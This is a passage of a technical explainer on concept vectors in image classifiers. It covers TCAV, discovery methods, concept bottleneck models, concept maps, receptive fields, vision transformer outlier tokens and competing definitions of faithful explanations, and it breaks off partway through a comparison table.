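# Whether concept vectors in vision models can locate concepts in images and faithfully explain decisions

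## Concept vectors and the claims made for them

A concept vector is a direction in the internal numbers of an image classifier that researchers take to stand for something people can name, such as "striped" or "red wing". The usual example is a network that recognises zebras. To test whether stripes help it do so, researchers can collect pictures of striped things, find the direction in which its internal numbers shift for those pictures, and check how moving in that direction changes the zebra output.

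Researchers make two claims for concept vectors. The first is that a vector for stripes shows where in a photograph the network detects them. The second is that the vector shows whether, and how strongly, the answer "zebra" depends on stripes. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, part of the network may respond to stripes in exactly the right place while the label depends on something else, such as dry grass.

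### What saliency maps leave out

The older way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap that weights each pixel by its influence on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed concept vectors partly to address the limits of saliency maps. Each map covers only one image, so if the ears are highlighted more strongly in one cat photograph than in another, a user has to go through many pictures by hand to learn how much ears matter for "cat" in general. The user also cannot choose which concepts the map highlights.

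Another complaint is that the map marks a region without showing which of its properties mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape was decisive. It also helps little in telling species apart, because such maps highlight the head or upper body of almost any bird. When the researchers split the same prediction into concepts, the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most.

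Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe the gap as being between "where" the model looks and "what" it sees there. Their example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network labels "shovel". An ordinary heatmap does little to explain the mistake. Their concept method attributes it to two patterns, which they interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants", and ski pants are typical of people who clear snow from a driveway. If this attribution is correct, it explains the error far more usefully than the heatmap does.

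### How a concept vector is learned

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the numbers it computes for a given image are its activations. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of this research, the activations form a coarse grid over the image. Each grid position holds one number per channel, and each channel responds to some pattern the network learned in training. The final layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which the network then turns into a probability.

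We can split a vision model into two parts at one layer. The first part turns an image x into a list of activations a, and the second part, h, turns a into the logit for one class, such as "zebra". If the layer has 1,000 activations, every image becomes a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction in that space.

Some researchers instead looked for a single channel that represents "striped". *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared single channels with weighted combinations of channels on a large collection of labelled images. The combinations recognised concepts better on average than the best single channel, and up to four times as well for some colours.

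To learn the vector, an analyst gathers probe images: a positive set that shows the concept and a negative set, usually random pictures, that does not. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine for one of their tests. The analyst runs every probe image through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Such a classifier draws a flat boundary through the space. The concept vector v is the line perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the positive side. For any new image, the concept score measures how far its activations reach in that direction:

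concept score = a · v

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the products. Some methods also divide by the squared length of v, which changes only the scale.

The simplest alternative subtracts the average activations of the negative images from the average for the positive images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also describes a variant that replaces the direction with a curved region of the activation space.

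The linear classifier rarely separates the groups perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts its typical accuracy at 80 to 95%. Researchers commonly read high accuracy as a sign that the network has encoded the concept, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) states this interpretation explicitly. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier uses whatever distinguishes the two sets of images. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the executives' suits and ties. The person who chooses the probe images names the concept vector, but the vector may represent more than that name, or something else.

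### From the vector to the TCAV score

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question of whether the network encodes the concept from the question of whether it uses the concept for its prediction. The accuracy of the linear classifier helps answer the first question. For the second, Kim and colleagues introduced a test called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors".

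TCAV starts from a directional derivative. Take the activations of a zebra photograph, move them a tiny step ε along v, and see whether the zebra logit goes up or down:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a), the gradient, lists how fast the logit changes as each activation changes. An example with two activations shows how S differs from the concept score. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and let a photograph have activations a = (5, 0), so that its concept score is 3. If the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. If the gradient is (4, −3), then S = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The concept score is still 3, but a small step towards "striped" no longer affects the logit.

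The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If a step towards "striped" raises the logit for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and a score of 0.5 no consistent influence.

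Any two sets of images yield a vector, even sets chosen at random, so Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless results by retraining each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random negative images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one widely used network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" ranked as the most important.

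The scores can also help explain a model's errors. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the concept for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade scored high for the mild grade. Consistent with this score, the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

The formula's weaknesses affect everything built on it. It counts how many slopes are positive but ignores their size, so 80 barely positive slopes give the same score as 80 steep ones. Schnoor and colleagues show that this makes the score unstable for concepts with little real influence. More probe images steady the vector, but the signs of the slopes can still flip from one run to the next. Their alternative replaces the count of signs with a graded measure. Fel and colleagues object to the derivative itself. It is a gradient, as used in many saliency maps, and gradients in large networks are noisy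 and get noisier the further the layer is from the output. A derivative also measures the effect of a very small change, so it doesn't show what the network would predict if the stripes were removed.

TCAV's claim is also narrow. It yields one number for each combination of concept, class and layer, and doesn't show where in an image the concept appears. Kim and colleagues flatten the grid of activations into one long list before they train the vector, so the dot product sums contributions from every position.

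### Three families of method

Later methods differ in whether people specify the concepts or an algorithm discovers them, and in whether the concepts are used to make the prediction or to analyse a trained model. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) classifies methods by these two distinctions. In practice, most fall into three families.

**Vectors from labelled examples.** TCAV, which belongs to this group, tests a concept that the user chooses. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) points out that someone has to think of the right concept and supply examples of it, and that the method gives no information about concepts nobody tests.

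**Vectors discovered without labels.** Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE, cuts the images of one class into segments at three levels of detail and runs each segment through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations and ranks the groups by TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the most important group showed players' jerseys and not the ball, which few people would have thought to test for. Of the 50 training images the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

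CRAFT, the method behind the shovel example, uses matrix factorisation instead of clustering. It puts the activations of many image crops in a table A, one crop per row, and approximates A as UWᵀ, where U and W are smaller tables with no negative entries. The columns of W are the concept vectors, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. A crop can therefore combine several concepts, whereas ACE assigns each segment to a single group.

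A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct activations by combining a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers developed SAEs mainly on language models and then applied them to vision models, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026).

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that clustering, factorisation and SAEs all solve the problem of reconstructing activations from a set of directions, but under different constraints. This problem has many solutions, and small changes in an SAE's settings can produce a very different set of directions that reconstructs the activations about equally well. Good reconstruction therefore does not establish that the directions are the ones the network itself uses.

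Discovery methods give the user a set of patterns with example images but no names. People have to add the names, as the review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) notes. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's concepts in one word, just over half on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. Even a pattern that everyone names alike may have no effect on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that coherent example images do not by themselves show such an effect.

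**Concept bottleneck models.** The third family builds the concepts into the classifier: a concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs to grade knee x-rays and to identify birds. For the birds, they used 112 of the labelled attributes in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A user can see which attributes the model predicted, change one that looks wrong, and see how the species prediction changes.

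The same experiments give a reason to doubt that a standard network always contains the concept vectors people look for. The CBMs got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear classifiers trained on a standard network's activations, which is how concept vectors are learned, got about 9% wrong. However, the CBMs were worse at identifying species, with an error of 20 to 24%, depending on the training scheme, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

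CBMs need concept labels for their training images, and few datasets have them. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid labelling the training images by building the bottleneck from concept vectors. They take a trained, frozen network, learn a vector for each concept from 50 pairs of probe images, compute an image's score on each vector, and train a simple linear classifier to predict the class from those scores alone. On CUB, this post-hoc CBM reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the original network.

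It also yields a concept importance for each prediction. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define this as the concept score multiplied by the weight the linear classifier gives the concept for the predicted class. The score alone would mislead, because a concept can score high and have almost no weight.

A CBM thus offers more than TCAV does, because it presents a single prediction as determined entirely by named concepts. But those concepts may not determine the whole decision. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid version that recovers nearly all the lost accuracy by adding a path from the activations to the class that bypasses the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that even without such a path, the concept scores can carry information that the concept names do not express.

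### How location entered

The claim that concept vectors can locate concepts in images came after TCAV. Fong and Vedaldi learned some of their vectors from images in which people had outlined the concept pixel by pixel, so those vectors were trained to mark regions. Such outlines are scarce, and most concept vectors are learned from probe images labeled only for whether the concept is present.

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, tried to map concepts in images using ordinary concept vectors. One of their networks classified faces as male or female. The vector for "sideburns" separated its probe images well, but its maps marked beards in general and never singled out sideburns. The researchers judged this by eye because the face dataset had no outlines to compare the maps with. They suggest that the network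 had learned facial hair as a whole, since finer distinctions would not have helped with its task. A user who saw only the concept score would have had no sign of this confusion between sideburns and beards.

More methods have since offered maps alongside concepts. CRAFT draws one for each of its concepts, and *ConEx* (2026) builds saliency maps from concept vectors. Aysel and colleagues state the expectation behind such maps in testable form. If "horn" is the most important concept for the answer "rhinoceros", a horn should be visible in the photograph, and the map should highlight it. This standard is hard to meet for the post-hoc CBMs they examine, because those models learn their vectors after global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions and so discards location. Any map must therefore use activations from before the pooling.

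## How a concept vector becomes a map of the image

A map needs a concept score for each location in the image, rather than a single score for the whole image. Whether a concept vector can provide these scores depends on how the analyst processed the grid of activations before learning the vector.

### Vectors with and without positions

Suppose a layer has 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. TCAV's flattened list then has 25,088 entries, and so does the concept vector, with 512 for each of the 49 positions. If the stripes are in the middle of most probe images, the vector can have most of its weight at the middle positions, and the same stripes will then count for less in a corner. Comparing the vector's length at each position, called the spatial norm, shows how uneven the weights are.

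An analyst can still draw a map from such a vector by plotting how much each position adds to the dot product, but the map mixes what is in the photograph with where the concept happened to appear in the probe images. Fel and colleagues similarly complain that a factorisation method from before CRAFT treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as two concepts.

The alternative is to average over positions. In a post-hoc CBM, the analyst averages the activations first and then learns the vector. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) instead learn a vector on the full grid and then average its parts. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) do the same with the simpler vector obtained by subtracting one average from the other. The order doesn't affect that vector, because every step is an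 average or a subtraction, but it generally does affect the vector from a trained linear classifier.

Either way, the resulting vector has 512 entries and no spatial dimensions. It is the same length as the activation vector at each grid position, so the analyst can apply it at every position.

### The pooled score as an average

Number the grid positions from 1 to N, and let a_p be the list of activations at position p. Global average pooling computes

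ā = (1/N) Σ_p a_p

and the concept score is the dot product of this average with v. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

concept score = ā · v = (1/N) Σ_p (a_p · v)

The position score at p is a_p · v. An image's concept score equals the average of its position scores, and the grid of position scores is the simplest concept map.

Take a 2 by 2 grid with two channels, the vector v = (0.8, 0.6) for "striped", and two images:

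| Position | Image 1: activations | Image 1: position score | Image 2: activations | Image 2: position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (3, 0) | 2.4 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Top right | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Bottom right | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| Average | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 |

The map of image 1 has a clear peak at the top left, while the map of image 2 is flat. After pooling, the two images have the same representation, so a post-hoc CBM computes the same concept score for both, gives the concept the same importance and predicts the same class. Shuffling the four cells of image 1 would also change only the map.

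Training on pooled scores therefore does not determine where in the image a score comes from. If the positive images for "striped" also tend to show grass, the vector may get part of its score from the grass, and the training does not penalise this. The map is still an exact breakdown of the concept score over the layer's grid, but its bright cells may not show the named concept.

### From position scores to a heatmap

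Aysel and colleagues use this breakdown to draw maps for post-hoc CBMs. Their technique, concept activation mapping (CoAM), weights each channel's grid by the matching entry of the concept vector and adds up the results:

CoAM value at p = (1/d) Σ_k v_k a_p,k = (a_p · v) / d

Here k runs over the d channels. The formula divides by the number of channels rather than the number of positions, which changes only the scale. For image 1 it gives 1.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The researchers then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. In their tests on bird photographs, the bright region often missed the body part named in the concept.

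A heatmap also needs a colour scale. If the software stretches every map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, any map that isn't flat will have a bright spot, even when the photograph does not contain the concept. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by taking the scale from the probe images. They summarise each probe image's map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, which gives more weight to high values. This mean is about 1.78 for image 1 and 1.1 for image 2, although their plain averages are equal. The median over the positive images sets the top of the scale, and the median over the negative images sets the bottom. A cell at full brightness therefore responds about as strongly as the peaks in a typical example of the concept.

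The method sets negative position scores to zero before scaling. This makes the map easier to read, but the map then leaves out negative scores that count toward the concept score. With the vector (0.8, −0.6), a cell with activations (3, 0) scores 2.4 and a cell with (0, 4) scores −2.4. An image made up of these two cells has a concept score of 0, but its map shows one bright cell and not the negative score that cancels it.

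### Vectors and channels matched to outlines

Location labels can settle what pooled training leaves open. *Network Dissection* (2017) describes a way to test single channels against Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. For each channel, the procedure finds the activation value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over every position in every image, as *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) specifies. It then enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image, marks everything above that value, and compares the marked area with the labelled area. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

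IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Two regions of equal size pass this threshold when they share just 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only 30%. The original work defends the threshold because other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That defence supports comparing networks, but not reading one channel's map as the outline of a concept.

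Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec uses the same kind of labels to learn a vector and not just to test a channel. It keeps only the top 0.5% of each channel's activations, sets the rest to zero, and computes

M_p = σ(Σ_k w_k a_p,k)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w until M is close to 1 inside the labelled area and close to 0 outside it. Apart from the thresholding and the squeezing, this is the same weighted sum as in CoAM. The difference lies in what the training penalises. If the label covers only the top left cell, a flat map like that of image 2 is now an error, whereas pooled training accepts it.

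This method requires pixel labels for every concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, replace the labels with a vision-language model, which places images and texts in a common space so that software can compare them. They attach a small side network to the classifier's pooled activations and train it to reproduce the vision-language model's description of each image. The gradient of a concept's score then gives the weight of each channel. This avoids pixel labelling but also removes the supervision of location, because the side network again learns from pooled activations. Their examples support Net2Vec's use of many channels, since the single channel that best matched a concept differed from one image to the next.

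### Maps from factorised activations

CRAFT gets some location information from how it prepares images. It takes crops from photographs, enlarges each one to the full input size and runs it through the network separately. For convolutional networks, it then averages the activations over all positions. A high coefficient for a concept indicates that the concept is somewhere in that crop, because the network received no other part of the photograph.

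For a whole photograph this advantage disappears. CRAFT keeps the concept vectors W fixed and looks for the non-negative coefficients u that best rebuild the pooled activations:

u = argmin over u ≥ 0 of ½ ‖ā − uWᵀ‖²

Each coefficient in u again describes the whole image. To find where in the image a coefficient comes from, Fel and colleagues calculate how u would change if individual pixels changed. A solver reaches u through many small steps, and following the derivative through each of them would be slow, so they differentiate the conditions that any solution must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation. Ordinary back-propagation then extends the derivative to the pixels. Any saliency method can now treat a concept's coefficient as if it were a class output, to produce what they call a concept attribution map.

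These maps helped people in one of three experiments. After studying examples with explanations, participants predicted the classifier's answers on new images. With huskies and wolves, participants who saw both concepts and maps were 1.53 times as accurate as those without explanations, compared with 1.38 times for those who saw only the concepts. For leaf images the difference was small (1.15 against 1.12), and for two species of fox neither version helped. The experiments measure whether maps are useful, and a map could be useful without marking the right pixels.

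Another option is to factorise before pooling, so that every position has its own coefficients. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, argue that pooling first assumes a concept is spread evenly over the image. They treat each grid position as a separate observation. While learning the vectors, they use a rough map of each named concept from a vision-language model. For a new image, they compute the coefficients from the classifier's own activations. On a convolutional network, their map for "maple neck" consistently marked the guitar's neck across pictures, while the map for a rival method's leading unnamed concept marked different parts in different pictures.

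Factorisation can also produce a different map than the dot product does from the same vector. Image 1 shows this if we add a second concept, "grey", with the vector (1, 0). The top left cell has activations (3, 0), exactly three times the "grey" vector. The best fit therefore gives "striped" a coefficient of 0 there, although its position score of 2.4 is the highest on the grid. At the bottom left, where the activations are (0, 2), the best fit gives "striped" 1.2 and "grey" 0. The factorised map therefore puts the stripes at the bottom left instead of the top left, where the dot-product map puts them.

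The image and the vector for "striped" are the same as before. Factorisation divides the activations among the concepts, so each concept's map depends on which others are in the set. The averaging identity also fails, since the four coefficients for "striped" average 0.3, while factorising the pooled activations (1, 0.5) gives about 0.83.

### Tracing a concept to the pixels

Gradients add no information at the layer where the analyst learned the concept vector. The gradient of a pooled concept score with respect to channel k is v_k/N at every position, so weighting the channels by their gradients, as the saliency method Grad-CAM does, reproduces the CoAM map except for its scale and the removal of negative values. To learn more, the analyst has to propagate the gradients back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

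Layer-wise relevance propagation makes a map by dividing the output score among the pixels, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10, and three units in the layer before it contributed 3, 1 and 1 to its activation. They receive relevance in proportion, so 6, 2 and 2. In Concept Relevance Propagation, Achtibat and colleagues let relevance pass only through chosen channels at one layer, so the map shows the pixels that contributed to the output through those channels. In their image of a Northern Flicker, the channel they named "red spot" marked the head. It was also the second most relevant concept at a red stripe in the tail feathers, which the overall heatmap had not made apparent.

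Motzkus and colleagues start from a user-defined concept instead of a set of channels. They pass relevance back from the output to the chosen layer, project it onto the concept vector, and pass the projected part back to the pixels. In an object detector, the maps for "wheel" concentrated on wheels, while the ordinary relevance map covered the whole object. The projection discards some relevance, so the pixel values no longer add up to the output score.

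The map's meaning depends on where the trace starts. CRAFT's maps start from the concept's coefficient and show which pixels produce it. Relevance maps start from a class or a detected object and show which pixels supported that output through the concept. For a "stripes" concept, the two methods could give different maps of a zebra behind a striped awning, because the awning may raise the concept's coefficient without contributing to "zebra".

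Visual-TCAV keeps the two apart. Its concept map is the same for every class, and a second calculation estimates the concept's importance for one class. This calculation uses integrated gradients: it moves the layer's activations in a straight line from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of the class logit along the way, and multiplies the average by the activations. Each activation thereby receives a share of the change in the logit. After rescaling these shares and keeping the positive ones, De Santis and colleagues compute

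concept importance = Σ_p m_p Σ_k q_k g_p,k

where g is the rescaled share, q is the concept vector without its negative entries, and m is the concept map on a scale from 0 to 1. For an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit. That is a plausible explanation of the error. But the map acts as a mask in this formula, so if it marks the wrong place, the importance will be wrong too. The numbers for overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" also cannot be added together.

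### Why a bright cell can mislead

CoAM, Visual-TCAV and the factorised maps all have only the resolution of a layer's grid, which is coarse in deep layers. On a 7 by 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid produces smooth blobs that look more precise than the 49 numbers behind them.

A larger problem is that each cell depends on far more than its own square. The part of the image that can influence a cell, its receptive field, grows with every layer. A filter that is f cells wide widens the field by (f − 1) × s pixels, where s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer's input. If three layers each have filters 3 cells wide and halve the grid's width and height, the field grows from 1 pixel wide to 3, then 7, then 15. The cells are then 8 pixels apart, so neighbouring fields overlap by almost half.

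Real networks have much larger receptive fields. For ResNet-18, the network in which Aysel and colleagues tested their maps, the same rule gives a receptive field 435 pixels wide at the last grid. A standard input image is 224 pixels wide, so every cell can draw on most or all of it. Layers can also move information sideways. If a filter copies into each cell the activation of the cell to its right, the response shifts one cell to the left, and several such layers can carry it far from the pixels that caused it. Training does not discourage such shifts in a classifier that averages over positions before producing its output.

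A cell can use at most the pixels in its receptive field. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have more influence because more paths through the network lead from them to the cell, which helps explain why maps from convolutional networks often look sensible. Earlier layers have smaller fields, and De Santis and colleagues obtained finer maps from them, for instance for the pews in a church. But the early layers of their networks did not recognise "car" well, so an analyst who moves to an earlier layer for a sharper map may no longer find the concept there. Tracing back to the pixels takes the receptive field into account, but it relies on gradients or relevance rules that are themselves approximations.

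### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. The network cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. An additional class token, not tied to any patch, collects information about the whole image, and the classifier usually uses it to make its prediction.

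A vision transformer's patch tokens form a grid, so an analyst can apply a concept vector to each of them. Patch size limits how fine the map can be. *ConEx* notes that a bird's beak may be split between several patches, and that current methods cannot cleanly separate a "yellow beak" from a "black eye" in the patch beside it. De Santis and colleagues left transformers out of their tests because a patch token can contain evidence from other parts of the image.

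Akash and colleagues also tried their method on a transformer, using 500 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Activations rebuilt from the concepts preserved 98% of the predictions, but the maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's entire head, and one for a crocodile concept highlighted the surrounding rock and water. Some concepts defined by colour or texture, such as the yellow peel of a banana, were located correctly. The researchers conclude that the method's localization does not transfer to this network, although its reconstruction does.

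The architecture may be part of the reason. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares a transformer with a network that passes information along the rows and columns of the patch grid, both trained on ImageNet. In most examples, the transformer's maps spread over several regions, while the other network's maps peak more sharply on the target object. A transformer knows the order of its patches mainly from position codes added to the tokens, and training for classification does little to make it preserve them. The paper's maps show similarity between patches and image regions, so they are only indirect evidence about concept vectors.

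Some patch tokens lose much of their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a family of transformers that Meta trained without labels. In the largest model, about 2% of patch tokens had activations roughly ten times as large as the rest, and these outliers were mostly on uniform background, such as empty sky. The researchers picked one token at random from each photograph in CUB and trained a linear classifier to name the bird's species from it. The classifier was right 18.6% of the time with ordinary patch tokens and 84.9% of the time with outliers, so a single outlier token often contained enough information to identify the bird, even though most outliers were on background.

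The outlier causes two problems for a concept map. It contains information about the bird but lies elsewhere in the image, and its length inflates the dot product. At the same angle to the concept vector, a token ten times as long gets ten times the position score. Darcet and colleagues remove the outliers by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can hold global information.

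Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced how the information gets into the background patches. In a large DINOv2 model without registers, the patches that became outliers first drew heavily on the class token, most strongly at layer 15, and grew in size about two layers later. Blocking this direct route reduced the average size of the outliers by 76.3% and changed other patches little, which is good evidence that the route plays a causal role. The remaining outliers were more than twice the size of ordinary background tokens, which suggests that there are other routes.

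In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) redesign the network so that its output is a linear combination of contributions from separate patches. They report that this moderately reduces performance.

Even with registers, a concept can be active in one place and depend on another. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 concepts on a DINOv2 model that had four registers. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It still depended on the animal, because it vanished when the researchers masked the animal out. A map of its tokens would instead suggest that the classifier relies on the background. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning roughly that the object is present, but not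 at this patch. Hundreds of other concepts seemed to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. They were active only on the registers, so a map of the patches would not show them.

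## What it means for a concept explanation to be faithful

A concept can be active in one part of an image but depend on another. Whether a map of its activations is then wrong depends on what the map has to agree with. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly and compare it with the explanation, so researchers use stand-in tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models.

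Papers on concept vectors use "faithful" for at least four kinds of agreement: with the model's outputs, with the effects of changing a concept, with the concept's name, and with the region where the concept is visible.

### Reproducing the model's outputs

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness through a surrogate, a simple rule that tries to compute the model's output from the explanation alone. Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, E(x) the explanation, s the surrogate and d a measure of distance. Then

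error = average over images x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output for every possible input. Suppose an explanation gives "red wing" a score of 3 and an importance of 2, and "yellow beak" a score of 1 and an importance of 0.5. A surrogate that multiplies each score by its importance and adds the results gets 6.5. If the model's logit is 9, the explanation fails to account for 2.5 of it.

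The result depends heavily on the surrogate. A surrogate that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and runs the rest of the classifier on them may match the outputs well, but a person who sees only scores and importances can't do that calculation. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want a surrogate that is as simple as possible, uses every part of the explanation and matches the outputs for all classes. Their measure, SURF, uses a linear surrogate.

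Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation that leads to different outputs has left something out, but the assumption is unsafe in the other direction because different reasoning can produce the same outputs.

A CBM satisfies this criterion by construction. In a post-hoc CBM, though, the match is with the CBM's own outputs, not those of the frozen network it was built from. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

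### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation that credits red wings with 2 points of the logit implies that the logit will fall by about 2 if the wings turn grey. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes a measure of the true effect:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the images rather than selecting images that already have it.

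The distinction matters when concepts occur together. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of data in which the vectors for "cat" and a colour are close together. TCAV may then link "cat" to the output even if the classifier uses only the colour. Swapping the animal while keeping the colour would show that "cat" has no effect.

The definition assumes that one concept can be changed without changing any others. This is easy in a computer-drawn scene but hard in a photograph, where removing a bird's wing also changes the bird's outline.

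Researchers also differ in where they make the change. *OCCAM* (2026) removes concepts from the image itself and records how the classifier's scores change. *Why Fake?* (2026) makes the change inside a deepfake detector. It splits an image's activations into a base part and a set of concept coefficients, replaces the coefficients with those of a second image, and checks whether the detector now gives the second image's answer. The detector did so in 87% of cases. This is good evidence that the coefficients contain what the detector uses, but not that the concepts are named correctly, since shuffling the names would not change the result.

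### Measuring the named concept

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the word to the step that turns activations into concept scores. Call this step π. It is faithful if it minimises

E over (x, c) of L(π(a), c)

where a stands for the activations of image x, c for its true concept labels, and L for a penalty on wrong scores. The average runs over the images the classifier will actually work on, so a vector can be faithful for bird photographs and unfaithful for drawings of birds.

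Under this definition, a vector is unfaithful if its scores disagree with the concept, regardless of the model's class output. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. A vector trained on such labels will give high "boat" scores to pictures of an empty sea, yet a class predictor trained on those scores may still work well. In their experiments, some post-hoc CBMs classified perfectly even though many of their concept predictions were wrong.

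### Relying on the right region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) examines which pixels a concept prediction depends on. It defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that is enough to predict the concept fully. For "red fruit", this is only the foreground. A concept predictor respects locality if its prediction stays the same when anything outside the region changes, so a predictor that detects "red fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl fails the test. No predictor can fail it for a concept that fills the whole image, because no pixels lie outside the region.

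Taken literally, the definition can accept the wrong region. If every red-winged bird in a dataset also had a red head, the head alone would be enough to predict "red wing" and would qualify as a local region. Ruling out the head requires knowing what "red wing" means, which the dataset's statistics do not provide.

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses a related criterion, counting an explanation as faithful if the concept response tends to change when the relevant regions are disturbed. The strength of this link depended heavily on the concept. Aysel and colleagues' standard, which they illustrate with the rhinoceros's horn, involves both the map and the concept score, so a failure could come from either.

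### One explanation, different verdicts

Suppose a post-hoc CBM has a concept named "red wing" whose vector actually responds to red heads. The concept score is 1 if the head is red and 0 otherwise, and a score of 1 adds 4 to the logit for one species. In 95 of 100 photographs, the head and wings are either both red or both not red.

| Criterion | What a test would find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the outputs | Score times weight gives exactly the points that the CBM adds | Met |
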